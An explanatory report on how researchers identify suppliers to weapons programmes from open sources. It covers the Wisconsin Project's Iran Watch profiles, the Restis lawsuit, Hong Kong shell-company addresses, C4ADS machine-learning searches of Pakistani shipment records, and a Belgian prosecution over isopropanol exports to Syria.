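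In *Testimony*, given to a Senate subcommittee, Milhollin (1997) used Dubai as an example. The database listed 22 Iranian companies in Dubai's free trade zone. The US embargo barred Americans from selling to them, but the Commerce Department had never published a list of such companies, so an exporter had no easy way to tell them from other Dubai traders. Milhollin concluded that the Iranian companies were probably getting American goods anyway.

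He also compared names in the database with export records, as the Project had done for Iraq. Between 1989 and 1993 the Commerce Department had approved exports worth $141,375 to China Precision Machinery, the company that made the anti-ship missiles Iran had recently bought. One item was a computer workstation for simulating wind effects, and Milhollin suggested that American equipment might have helped to build the missiles. The records show only that the department approved sales to the company. Modems, cables and adapters made up about 60 per cent of the value.

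The Risk Report began as a paper newsletter. As the names accumulated, the Project put the profiles on CD and then, in 2001, on a secure website. The database now profiles thousands of companies, government bodies and individuals, and covers advanced military technology and sanctions evasion as well as weapons of mass destruction. It has users in some 40 countries. About ten years after its launch, Iran Watch had a list of about 1,000 entities, which banks and freight forwarders used in their screening systems, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Watch Supports Sanctions Compliance, Analyzes Nuclear Diplomacy*.

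Private foundations paid for the early Risk Report. When the database went online, its funding shifted to government grants and subscriptions, and the US State Department now pays for some countries' access. The Wisconsin Project also trains foreign export control officials in cooperation with the State and Defense Departments, according to its *About Us* page.

This funding could affect the choice of targets even if no official asks to add or omit a name, because an organisation that sells to licensing officers is likely to concentrate on the countries those officers have to watch. The Risk Report's first issue, in 1995, carried several articles on India's nuclear programme. The Wisconsin Project now says its senior analysts work on Iran, Russia, China and North Korea, all of which the United States restricts.

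Besides funding, another possible explanation is the availability of documents. American agencies publish their reasons for sanctioning a firm, and few other governments publish as much. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Watch* reports that private foundations fund it, yet it too relies heavily on American officials. Of 25 short entries in its *Featured Suppliers*, 16 cite a US government department, two cite a UN panel and one cites the European Union. The two projects share staff, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that the available documents influence the list at least as much as the funding does. Either way, the list probably underrepresents suppliers that do not interest Washington.

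### From a lead to an entry

A Risk Report profile has five groups of fields:

- identifiers, which include the main name, aliases, the name in its original script, addresses and telephone numbers
- sanctions and trade restrictions on the entity
- risk activity, meaning its work related to weapons programmes and the facilities, products and projects involved
- procurement efforts, including sensitive imports and exports and attempts to obtain controlled items
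- company information, such as parents, subsidiaries, clients and key personnel

The Project says its analysts research and vet each profile using reliable open sources. The finished profiles show fairly well how they do this.

A supplier profile starts with a lead, which may come from a new sanction, a court file or a UN report. One researcher monitors official lists of restricted parties for changes. But many entities in the Risk Report appear on no public list, so analysts must also find names themselves. Some analysts work in Persian or Russian and can use sources that an exporter who reads only English could not.

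The analyst then has to establish who the entity is. Iran Watch's *Emily Liu*, a profile of a Chinese national whom the US Treasury accuses of supplying Iran's military, gives four other versions of her name in Latin letters and one in Chinese characters. The characters matter because different Chinese names can have the same Latin spelling. Addresses also help, though they can be uncertain. The two in her profile name the same village but place it in different towns. A real factory is easier to locate. Iran Watch's *Joemars Machinery and Electric Industrial Co Ltd*, a profile of a Taiwanese machine-tool maker, gives three street addresses, a telephone number and a website.

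The profile then describes the alleged supply, and the wording can be much narrower than "supplied". UN investigators found German pressure transmitters in cruise missiles that Houthi rebels in Yemen had fired at Saudi Arabia. Iran Watch describes an Iranian electronics company as the last entity known to have had custody of one shipment of them, in March 2018. This means only that the paper trail ended there. The firm may have passed the transmitters to the missile makers directly or through someone else.

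Company registers then help the analyst connect the entity with its owners and affiliates. For instance, Iran Watch's *Chipwinone Electronics* names the Hong Kong director of an electronics distributor and gives 2020 as its year of incorporation there. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in June 2022, so it may have been trading from Hong Kong for about two years before an exporter could find it on any official list.

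A supplier profile also needs to show its evidence. The Risk Report is available with or without footnotes, and as a data file that customers can load into their own systems, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Our Research*. A licensing officer or bank clerk needs the footnoted version to check whether an entry rests on a court file or a newspaper article.

Finally, someone has to review the entry and keep it current. The Scoville Fellowship, which places young researchers with the Project, says it has five full-time staff. A group that small cannot recheck thousands of profiles very often. Staff probably update a profile after an event such as a new sanction or indictment, and may not check the others for years.

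### One profile, line by line

Abascience Tech, a trading company in Beijing and Hong Kong, is a useful example because several documents behind its profile are public. The US Treasury sanctioned Emily Liu and three of her companies, including Abascience, in July 2017. In January 2024 American prosecutors charged Liu and three other Chinese nationals with smuggling electronic components to Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the charges in *Chinese Nationals Charged with Illegally Exporting U.S.-Origin Electronic Components to Iran* (2024).

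In a case study of the prosecution, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) dates the scheme from May 2007 to at least July 2020. Liu and her associates presented themselves as representatives of several Chinese companies, whose names they used interchangeably. One of these companies, Abascience, advertised itself as a professional supplier of electronic components. The alleged customers included Shiraz Electronics Industries, which makes radars and missile guidance equipment for the Iranian military.

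The Treasury's announcement would have given an analyst the company's name, the date of the sanction and the alleged customer. Corporate records could identify the owners, and the indictment later added the dates and the method. The table grades individual statements from the Iran Watch profile. The sources in its middle column are partly reconstructed.

| Statement in the profile | Probable source | Kind of evidence |
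|---|---|---|
| The Treasury put the company on its sanctions list on 18 July 2017 | The list itself | An official act that anyone can check. The reason for it is a government allegation |
| Emily Liu used the company to buy for Shiraz Electronics Industries | The Treasury's announcement | Government allegation, which prosecutors later developed into criminal charges |
| Liu fully owned the Beijing branch | Corporate records | Fact about ownership, if the records are accurate. It does not show what the company sold |
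| In 2008 the Hong Kong branch's shareholders included Liu and Zhong Yan Lai | Hong Kong's company register | The same, and true only for that date |
| The company "has supplied military items to Iran" | Not stated | The analyst's own summary |

The table includes no court findings or press reports. Even the most detailed account of Abascience's business, an indictment, is a set of allegations that prosecutors still have to prove.

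The last line of the table is the weakest because it names no source and goes further than the charges, which concern dual-use components rather than "military items". The analyst may have had other evidence, but a reader cannot tell. Liu's full profile cites the Treasury when it calls her the leader of an arms proliferation network. A short entry on *Featured Suppliers*, apparently also about her, makes the same statement in almost the same words but, like the last line of the table, names no source.

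Yanlai Zhong, one of the people charged alongside Liu in 2024, appears to have the same name as the 2008 shareholder Zhong Yan Lai, whose surname is written first. The connection with Liu's company makes the match much more likely than the name alone would. A careful analyst would still record it as probable until another detail, such as an identity number, confirmed it.

### What it means to be on the list

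Iran Watch's *Alphabetical List of Suppliers* covers people, companies and governments "thought to have supplied" technology, equipment, material or expertise that would help Iran build nuclear, chemical, biological or advanced conventional weapons, or long-range missiles. The Wisconsin Project believes the information is reliable but does not guarantee that it is fully accurate or complete, and it invites corrections. Inclusion therefore means that an analyst has found published evidence of such supply and thinks it credible, not that the supplier broke a law or knew where its goods were going.

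The Treasury's sanctions froze any assets that Abascience had under American jurisdiction and prohibited Americans from dealing with it. Sanctions list entries can be very brief, however. Liu's entry in *Sanctions List Search*, run by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), gives her date of birth, passport and identity-card numbers, and a link to Shiraz Electronics Industries. An exporter can use these details to check whether a customer is the same Emily Liu, but would need the Treasury's announcement or the Iran Watch profile to learn what she is supposed to have done.

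United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group, keeps a third kind of list. Its Iran Business Registry covers companies that do any business with or in Iran, even in healthcare, and records whether they have stopped. The group relies on media reports and academic sources. Its entries include the ship inspection company Lloyd's Register, the parent company of British Airways and a Brazilian food producer. A company can be listed for legal sales unrelated to weapons.

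Converting the lists to data can easily obscure these differences. OpenSanctions, a service that gathers sanctions and similar lists into a common format, labels the registry as a non-official source but includes it in its default collection. A user who downloads that collection therefore gets the food producer together with parties under actual sanctions.

### How an entry can be wrong

Common names are one cause of mistaken identity. OFAC classes "Emily Liu" as a weak alias, meaning a name so general that searching for it would produce many false positives. Even rare names can produce false matches in automated searches. Liu's profile includes an address in Weifang City, and a man called Zhong Weifang owned a firm that provided her network with an address in Hong Kong. Liu and Zhong are connected through that firm, but the shared word "Weifang" is a coincidence. Automated name matching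 has to deal with thousands of such coincidences.

Entries also go out of date. PASNA, an Iranian supplier of electronic parts, changed its trade name in 2018 after the Treasury sanctioned it, according to an Iran Watch report on Iran's drone industry. A search for the new name would have found nothing in a list that had only the old one. Iran Watch's profile of Sunrising, a Hong Kong supplier, lists two companies of that name. One began in 2013 and closed in 2017, while the other was founded in 2016 and remained active. An exporter who read only about the first would think that the supplier no longer existed.

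An analyst may also count the same evidence several times, a danger familiar from the lists of Iraq's suppliers. The charges against Liu appear in the Commerce Department's press release, the Institute's case study and Iran Watch, but all three depend largely on the prosecutors' documents. Sources can also become circular. The Wisconsin Project says the United States, the United Nations and the European Union have used its research to decide which Iranian entities' assets to freeze. If a profile then cites the freeze as evidence, one finding by the Project may look like two independent ones. An analyst can guard against this by recording where each source got its information, as well as what it claims.

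### The Restis lawsuit

Publishing a name can also lead to a lawsuit. In May 2013 United Against Nuclear Iran accused Victor Restis, a Greek shipowner, and a bank he chaired of acting as a front for Iran's oil ministry. The group relied on two letters dated April 2012 and said the second corroborated the first. Restis sued it for defamation in New York that July. He alleged that both letters were forgeries and that the group got them from the same man, who he said had stolen millions of dollars from him. If that was true, the second letter was not evidence that the first was genuine.

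The dispute widened in February 2014, when the group accused Restis's company of sending a cargo ship to an Iranian port. The company replied that the ship had carried food legally, generally on behalf of major American firms. Restis claimed that the campaign had cost him and his company more than $3 billion and that banks had begun demanding proof that even small payments had no connection with Iran.

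Judge Edgardo Ramos (2014) allowed the defamation claim in *Restis et al v. American Coalition Against Nuclear Iran, Inc. et al* to go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so he did not decide whether the group's statements were false. But he rejected several defences that would interest anyone who publishes a supplier list. Advocacy groups have no blanket immunity for false accusations. Presenting an accusation as an opinion does not protect it if the facts behind it are false. Someone who repeats a libel can be as liable as the person who first published it.

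The phrase "thought to have supplied" might therefore give a publisher little protection under New York law. Carefully citing an official document is safer, because the state protects fair and true reports of official proceedings. Attribution also helps the reader, so the short entries that omit it carry more risk for both publisher and reader.

In September 2014 the US government, which was not a party to the case, intervened and argued that the lawsuit would expose state secrets. It would not even say publicly which agency was concerned. Judge Ramos dismissed the case in March 2015 after reading classified statements (Ramos 2015, *Opinion and Order*). He acknowledged that the dismissal was especially harsh because the plaintiffs could not be told the reason for it, and said it was not a decision on the merits.

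No court found the group's statements about Restis true or false, and both sides have claimed more than the ruling supports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some State Secrets Cases Are a Secret, Govt Says* reports that the group maintained that all its statements about him were true. Its lawyer called the suit "meritless" after the dismissal, while Restis's lawyer spoke of leaving the "court of public opinion to set the record straight", according to Courthouse News.

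The case therefore cannot serve as an example of either a false accusation or a correct one, and it concerned oil, banking and shipping rather than dual-use goods. It does show what a publisher can face, since the group spent about twenty months defending itself and escaped through a government intervention that few other publishers could expect. Ramos cited one precedent closer to supplier tracking, in which the manufacturer Terex had sued over statements that it had illegally supplied military equipment to Iraq. There, too, the government successfully claimed that some of the evidence was a state secret.

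### Hong Kong shell companies and the listing of addresses

Liu's network also shows that a company name may be of little use once someone has published it. The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* traces her companies through Hong Kong firms known as company secretaries. These firms set up companies for clients, prepare their annual returns and often give them an address to use. Most of this business is ordinary, and the same firm may serve both honest traders and smugglers.

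In 2014 Liu's sister hired Vfon, a company secretary in Room 1605A of the Ho King Commercial Center, to act for Raytronic, a company in the network. The following year she registered another, Raybeam Optronics, through Vfon. Both closed after the Treasury sanctioned them in 2017. By then Vfon was also acting for a new company, Innovia, which supplied components for Iranian missiles and radars. In 2023 Vfon's owner moved Jinzhong, another of his company secretaries, into Room 1605 to take over the business. Liu's brother-in-law used Jinzhong in 2024 to set up another supplier, Micro Device.

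When the Treasury sanctioned Innovia and Micro Device in October 2025, Micro Device was less than two years old, but Innovia was about eight. Suppliers can evidently keep using a company name for years if nobody notices it. They abandon it once it is published, because a sanctioned shell company is easy to close and cheap to replace. A list of only Raytronic and Raybeam would have been accurate after 2017 but almost no help in identifying Innovia.

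The addresses and the company secretaries changed more slowly. Rooms 1605 and 1605A had served the network for about a decade, and for much of that time an analyst could have linked a new company to an old one by its room number. The Bureau of Industry and Security made use of this on 12 June 2024, when it added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List because of diversion to Russia, as Heinichen and Dulberg explained to the electronics trade in *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List*. An exporter now needs a licence to ship any item the Commerce Department controls to a listed address, even if the company there is new.

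The policy is meant to pressure the company secretaries too. If one smuggler can get a secretary's address listed, all the secretary's other clients suffer, so the secretary has a reason to turn smugglers away. American rules also require exporters to treat a near-match to a listed address, or an address shared with a sanctioned company, as a warning sign that needs further checks.

Some evidence suggests that the addresses reveal suppliers whose names are not yet known. When the Treasury sanctioned a group of suppliers to Iran's drone and missile programmes, Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, found that two of them had used addresses already on the Entity List because of Russia. An exporter who checked addresses would have had reason to stop before the Treasury published either name.

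The same research found that one of the two suppliers shared a single room, at least on paper, with more than 130 other entities. Kharon counted over 1,400 entities at the sixteen addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey that the bureau listed in 2024, an average of nearly 90 at each. The count does not show how many deal in sensitive goods. If most do not, listing addresses affects many innocent companies for each smuggler it stops, although those companies can at least apply for a licence or move.

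The company secretaries that serve smugglers can also move. Tenyan, a secretary on the same floor as Room 1605, had served suppliers to both Iran and Russia. It moved to another building within about a month of its office being listed in June 2024. Jinzhong left Room 1605 in January 2025, nine months before the bureau listed it. Jinzhong also resigned as secretary of Micro Device and of a shipping company, about a month after each was sanctioned. This suggests that it feared being associated with sanctioned companies, though it had not turned them away earlier.

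The bureau extended the policy to Iran in October 2025, when it listed three Hong Kong addresses connected with Liu's network along with 26 companies and other entities (Kharon, 2025). According to the Wisconsin Project's account, apparently from early 2026, the policy was still in force and covered eighteen addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey. The Project recommended that the bureau also list the new addresses of company secretaries that move but keep serving smugglers. It had traced Tenyan to its new office and Jinzhong to two more, and apparently none of the three was on the list.

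## Pakistan's nuclear purchasing traced through shipment records

A purchasing network can change its company names and addresses and still buy the same goods from the same foreign sellers. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American non-profit that analyses public data, used this pattern to look for companies buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme. It searched millions of shipment records for firms whose purchases resembled those of buyers already under restriction, rather than building profiles by hand. *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) describes this search. C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, also spent two years automating parts of the work. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports the results.

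### From 55 known buyers to 46 suspects

C4ADS started with buyers named in current and past editions of the Entity List and of Japan's End User List, a similar list of foreign organisations involved in activities such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Analysts searched for these names, allowing for variant spellings, in more than 4 million records covering over three years of Pakistani trade. They found shipments to 55 of the more than 100 listed entities, so nearly half apparently left no record that C4ADS could match. Some may not import anything themselves, and others may buy under names that nobody has published.

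Next, the analysts identified every foreign company that had shipped goods to any of the 55, which gave them 955 suppliers. They then identified every Pakistani company that had bought from any of those suppliers. The resulting network had 3,080 members, Pakistani and foreign, connected by 35,872 shipments.

A network of that size contains too many ordinary businesses to investigate, so C4ADS focused on the 33 foreign sellers that had supplied at least two of the 55 listed buyers, which it called "central suppliers". It compared the goods, addresses and corporate connections of their other Pakistani customers with those of the listed buyers. It then shortlisted 46 Pakistani companies that no government had listed but that it considered likely to be buying for the nuclear programme.

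The search starts from a set of known buyers. Few buyers in India are restricted, so C4ADS used more than 40,000 public tenders for India, in which nuclear facilities invite bids or announce contracts. It found 222 companies that had worked for seven facilities outside international inspection, including 86 that had worked for more than one. Unlike the Pakistani records, the tenders directly linked each contractor to the facility it served. But India is exempt from some of the nuclear suppliers' trade restrictions, and Margolin cautions that business with these contractors is not necessarily illicit.

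### How the search reaches an innocent firm

The small network in this table is invented. The figures are numbers of shipments.

| Buyer in Pakistan | Harbour Trading, Hong Kong | Rhine Valves, Germany | Orchid Machinery, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed buyer A | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Listed buyer B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted front company | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dairy | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottling plant | 0 | 5 | 0 |
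| Another unlisted front company | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The analysts start with A and B, whose records lead them to Harbour and Rhine. The other customers of these two sellers are a front company, the dairy and the bottling plant. Rhine has only one listed customer, so the analysts do not count it as a central supplier, and they exclude the bottling plant as a result. They keep the front company and the dairy because both buy from Harbour.

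The dairy has done nothing wrong. It needs pressure transmitters for its pasteuriser, and Harbour sells them. An analyst may notice that the dairy makes only three of its five purchases from Harbour, while the front company makes all nine of its purchases there. But a smaller dairy that bought everything from Harbour would look like the front company in these figures, and the analyst could clear it only by checking its address or owners, or by making a telephone call. If Harbour had 300 customers in Pakistan, the search would return all of them.

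The search misses the front company that buys from Orchid because Orchid has no listed customers. The search can find only buyers that share a seller with someone the authorities have already caught. A weapons programme could exploit this by giving each front company its own supplier, but it would then have to find many more willing sellers.

### Who the sellers were

About a third of the 33 central suppliers were in mainland China and 18 per cent in Hong Kong. The United Arab Emirates and the United States had 9 per cent each, and Germany, Italy and Singapore 6 per cent each. C4ADS repeated the exercise starting from the 46 suspects and found another 54 important suppliers, with a similar spread of countries. This is limited confirmation, because C4ADS had chosen the 46 partly for buying from the original 33. Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, provides a better check,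 having identified at least 20 main suppliers of Pakistan's nuclear and missile industries in 2016, mostly in mainland China, Hong Kong, Dubai and Singapore.

The buyers may have controlled some of the sellers. In the Emirates, 60 per cent of the central suppliers were in free trade zones, where companies disclose little. At least three of them appeared to share staff or other identifying details with suspect firms in Pakistan. Iraq had earlier controlled one of its own suppliers, Matrix Churchill.

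Margolin's main example is Sunton Tech, a Hong Kong electronics seller that no government had listed. In 2016 and 2017, Sunton made at least 60 recorded shipments to Integrated Solutions, an alias of a Pakistani missile and drone organisation that had been on the Entity List since 2014. Sunton also sent 23 shipments to six other companies that the United States listed between December 2016 and March 2020. At least one of these, United Engineering, was listed only after the last recorded shipment, so a check of the list at the time would not have found it.

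Two of the 46 suspects also bought from Sunton. One, Innovative Equipment, gave an address also used by an organisation reported to have made purchases for Khan Research Laboratories, part of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The other was apparently Galaxy Corporation, which Project Alpha described in 2016 as a probable front for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. Therefore, not all the suspects were new to specialists, although C4ADS presents the group as previously unknown.

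None of this proves that Sunton broke the law. A shipment record does not show whether the seller had a licence or needed one, and C4ADS says that naming a company does not imply a violation. The records also describe the goods too vaguely to establish whether they required a licence. The central suppliers often sold valves, graphite powder, milling machines, pressure transmitters and frequency inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, and only some versions of each need a licence.

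### Matching misspelled names

Customs clerks and shippers do not write company names consistently. Arterburn and colleagues give the invented example of Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd. A simple cleaning program can match "Big Technology Electronics Company" to this firm, but it will probably miss "Big Tech Electric". A search for listed names then misses shipments recorded under that variant, even though the buyer has made no effort to hide.

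C4ADS trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, to find listed firms' shipments. Each tree sorts records through a series of questions, such as whether the buyer's address is in a certain district or whether the seller has dealt with a listed firm. Because the program uses addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names, it can identify a listed firm's shipment even when the name is garbled.

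Such a program normally learns from examples of both kinds, here shipments to listed firms and shipments to everyone else. C4ADS had reliable examples of only the first kind, because the remaining records mixed innocent trade with shipments to listed firms that the name search had missed. Treating them all as innocent would have trained the program to ignore the shipments it was supposed to find. C4ADS therefore used positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the remaining records as unknown.

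One standard form of this method uses a simple correction. Suppose the name search catches half of all shipments to listed firms. Even a record that certainly belongs to a listed firm then has only a 50 per cent chance of carrying the label. If the program estimates a 40 per cent chance that a certain record carries the label, the chance that it belongs to a listed firm is:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, or 80 per cent

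The correction assumes that the shipments caught are typical of those missed. This is reasonable when the two differ only in a clerk's spelling, but much less so when the missed shipments belong to unidentified companies, which may buy different goods from different sellers. This may be why C4ADS found that its model performed poorly at discovering new companies.

The model performed well on shipments to companies already known. It captured 12,000 additional shipments, as much as doubling the number flagged, and saved analysts 200 hours of processing. These shipments involved entities that governments had already listed, so the result is useful to a customs office but does not identify new entities. Summaries of the project have blurred this distinction. NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds* says that automation could help identify twice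 as many potential high-risk entities.

C4ADS also tried the model on a weekly batch of new data. The model flagged 46 of 6,179 shipments, or about 0.7 per cent. Analysts reviewed these in roughly an hour and judged two to be false positives. They also found several shipments to listed firms that the manual search had missed. One vessel had carried several of the flagged shipments, so the analysts examined the rest of its cargo and found deliveries to other suspect firms. They circulated a report within two days of the goods' arrival.

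If the other 44 flags were correct, about 96 per cent of the model's flags were right. However, this result covers a single week, and C4ADS does not say how many of the 6,133 shipments the model did not flag were relevant. A program that flagged only the most obvious cases could match that rate while missing most of the relevant shipments.

### Looking for unusual shipments

C4ADS searched for new companies using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. The rebuilt record is accurate only if the original follows the patterns in the network's training data.

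If shipment records had just two figures, weight and value, and the value in ordinary trade were always twice the weight, the network would need to keep only the weight. It would rebuild a shipment with weight 3 and value 6 perfectly. But it would also rebuild a shipment with weight 3 and value 14 as 3 and 6, and the large squared error, (14 − 6)² = 64, would mark that shipment as unusual. Real shipment records can have hundreds of fields, so a record may stand out for a combination that no analyst would think to look for.

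C4ADS trained its autoencoder on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to Pakistan's weapons programmes. It then ran every record through the autoencoder, and analysts examined companies without reported links whose reconstruction errors were as large as those of the linked companies. The process produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data. At least four of these companies later appeared on the Entity List.

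One lead was a company about half an hour from a laboratory and enrichment plant. It had bought lathes, bearings, valves and heat exchangers, but analysts found no trace of its business online or in company registers. The network search had missed it because, like the front company that buys from Orchid in the invented example, it had no recorded trade with companies already linked to weapons programmes. During the project, the US Commerce Department took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers.

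Unusual trade is often innocent, however. A hospital importing its first radiotherapy machine might produce a larger error than a front company ordering valves. The network may also learn to reconstruct front companies' shipments with little error if enough of them are in its training data. C4ADS removed the shipments of suspected companies, but those of undiscovered ones stayed in as examples of ordinary trade.

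### What the later listings prove

The main evidence for both methods is that the US Commerce Department listed some of the companies C4ADS had identified with them, at least six from the network search and four from the autoencoder. Arterburn and colleagues report "at least ten" in total, while NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* reports "as many as ten".

How impressive this is depends on how many companies C4ADS had flagged. Margolin's figure of 3,080 covers the whole Pakistani network, including the 55 listed buyers and the 955 foreign companies that had sold to them. Most of the other 2,070 or so were probably ordinary customers like the dairy. Arterburn and colleagues wrongly call all 3,080 "new entities of concern", which would make six only about 0.2 per cent of the companies flagged.

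The 46 suspects are a fairer denominator, and six out of 46 would be 13 per cent. Even this may be wrong, because the 2021 study does not name the six, and some of them may not be among the 46. The 46 included only unlisted companies, so any that the government listed before publication would not be counted. Kepler Corporation, for example, which C4ADS had been monitoring for months, appears in *Trick of the Trade* as a listed buyer. Others among the six may be foreign sellers, which were never part of the 46.

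A company's absence from the list does not show that it is innocent, either. Arterburn and colleagues note that a government may lack intelligence on a company or have policy reasons not to name it. The true success rate could therefore be well above 13 per cent.

A listing is also not independent proof that C4ADS was right. In a blog post dated 16 March 2020, Margolin and Bukharin (2020) described the trade of Kepler, NESTACC and the Emirati company Pegasus General Trading. The Commerce Department published additions to the Entity List the same day, and it added Pegasus that month. The timing may be a coincidence, but if officials had seen the research, the listing would be circular evidence for it.

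The number of missed companies matters just as much, and neither study measured it. The six hits would be half of the Pakistani buyers the department listed in the period if it listed 12, but only a tenth if it listed 60. C4ADS could test this with its existing data by starting only from companies listed before 2018 and counting how many of those listed later the search finds. It would also need to check how often the search picks out ordinary importers.

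Even a correct identification may not stop the trade. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes how the network around Pegasus and NESTACC kept acquiring sensitive goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme after the 2020 listing.

### Later and related work

The C4ADS models predate the current generation of language models, and some later research has applied AI to text instead of shipments. In *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information*, Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2022) processed more than 4 terabytes of scientific literature, collected using 638 nuclear terms in English, Russian, Korean and Arabic. They used BERT, an early language model, to represent the meaning of each document, and other programs to extract and connect the scientists, institutions and topics. Much of the material was irrelevant, and filtering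 removed between 41 and 78 per cent of the documents in the four largest collections. The result shows who has nuclear expertise, which may help to identify an end user but not its suppliers.

A current language model could probably match company names across alphabets and sort vague descriptions of goods better than the tools available in 2021, but it could not recover a technical specification that the shipper left out.

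Comparing whole purchasing networks is an older idea that may be more useful against companies that keep changing their names. A network that closed all its front companies and opened new ones might keep much the same shape. *Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, treated companies as points and shipments as lines between them, then estimated how many changes would turn one network into another. The laboratory described its results as preliminary.

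By 2026 the US government was also using AI on trade data to catch tariff evasion, according to Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026). A White House report linked more than 40 countries to a higher risk of illegal transshipment. Unlike C4ADS, customs officers can check a flagged shipment by demanding documents from the importer or opening the container.

### From national statistics to a court case in Antwerp

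Researchers without shipment records can use national trade statistics, which are free but don't name companies. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves and verifies evidence of human rights violations in Syria, tried this after the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. International chemical weapons inspectors had found that the sarin was made with isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant. The EU had required a licence since September 2013 to export isopropanol to Syria at concentrations of 95 per cent or more.

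The group explained its method in *Methodology* (2018), published on the investigative website Bellingcat. It began with Comtrade, the UN database of trade statistics from more than 170 countries. Comtrade recorded about 1,280 tonnes of exports to Syria since 2014 under the relevant HS code, 290512, mostly from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon. But the code covers propanol, which needed no licence, as well as isopropanol, and UN statisticians confirmed that they could not separate the two. The group concentrated on Belgium because it was the only EU member still reporting such exports.

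It then worked with Kristof Clerix, a reporter at the Belgian magazine *Knack*. Belgium's three regions issue export licences separately. In reply to freedom-of-information requests, Brussels and Wallonia told Clerix that nobody had applied to export isopropanol to Syria. Flanders already published its licensing decisions, which included a refusal to let €1.93 million of other dual-use chemicals go to Syria. Belgian customs confirmed shipments under the code.

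A judge who speaks for the Antwerp criminal court told the reporters that the summons named AAE Chemie Trading, a chemical wholesaler, and two firms that had handled administration and logistics, Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics. According to Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018), the charges covered 24 shipments between May 2014 and December 2016. The shipments contained acetone, methanol, dichloromethane and 165 tonnes of isopropanol, of which 96 went to Syria and 69 to Lebanon. Other reports give the isopropanol total as 168 tonnes.

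Customs had begun the prosecution in late March 2018, before the story appeared on 18 April, and had already offered AAE a settlement, which it did not accept. The statistics led the reporters to the right country, but without the prosecution they might never have learned which companies were involved.

The companies said that they had not known a licence was required and that customs had checked every export to Syria. According to a press report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*, AAE added that it had traded with private Syrian partners for 20 years and that none of them seemed to be on "any suspicious list". If so, checking the customers against a supplier database would not have stopped the sales; the exporter had to check the chemical and its concentration.

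A finance ministry spokeswoman said the companies had not listed isopropanol on the shipping documents, according to The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports Syria*. Even so, the exports appeared in Belgium's statistics, perhaps because the companies declared the goods under the broader category.

On 7 February 2019 the law firm Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019) reported that the court had convicted all three companies of breaching the sanctions by exporting without a licence. It fined them a total of about €921,000 but suspended all but €200,000. AAE's manager received a suspended four-month prison sentence, and a manager of the other two companies received a twelve-month prison sentence. Belgian customs had no sign that anyone had used the isopropanol for sarin, and knew only of its use in the paint industry.

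National statistics can also miss indirect sales. In 2019 the Syrian Archive and two legal groups asked the German and Flemish authorities to investigate chemicals that had reached Syria through Switzerland in 2014, according to TRIAL International's *German and Belgian authorities react to new findings on chemicals’ exports* (2019). Manufacturers in Germany and Belgium had made the chemicals, which included isopropanol. A search for direct exports from EU countries to Syria might not find such a sale.

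### What shipment records leave out

C4ADS tested whether it could find suspicious shipments by looking for the HS codes of controlled goods. The codes were too broad to help much in finding new companies, so it relied on trading patterns instead. Shippers can also lie about the goods. *Using open data to combat transnational criminal networks* (Vira and Hansen, 2016) describes two consignments of ivory that left Kenya as tea leaves, a product exempt from extra screening at the port. The traffickers first named a company in Dubai as the recipient. They then changed the destination several times while the containers were at sea and finally sent them to Vietnam, so a database that kept only the original record would have listed the wrong goods and the wrong buyer.

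Smuggled goods that never pass through customs leave no record. Corrupt or politically motivated officials may alter or omit records. Even when both governments report honestly, their figures can differ widely if importers lie. China reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States in 2025 than American customs recorded receiving, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China’s $112 billion cargo gap shows record U.S. tariff evasion*.

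The data are also laborious to combine and expensive to keep current. By 2021, C4ADS had more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers, in different languages and formats, and some sources offered much less detail than others. For the Pakistan study alone, it had to combine 46 raw files. Buying the data once is enough for a historical study, but catching a shipment on arrival requires buying new data continually.

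Arterburn and colleagues warn that governments may also restrict access to their records, remove details or publish in formats that are hard to collect in bulk. Russia stopped publishing its detailed trade statistics in April 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Researchers can sometimes identify suppliers without the exporting country's records by using the importing country's records instead. C4ADS identified mainland Chinese suppliers this way, from Pakistan's import records. But import records show only the final sale, not where the Chinese seller got the goods. A manufacturer whose product passed through two Chinese traders before reaching Pakistan would not appear as the shipper. If Pakistan closed its own records, C4ADS would no longer be able to identify the Chinese sellers either.

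## Pressure gauges for Iran's centrifuges: few makers and still a leak

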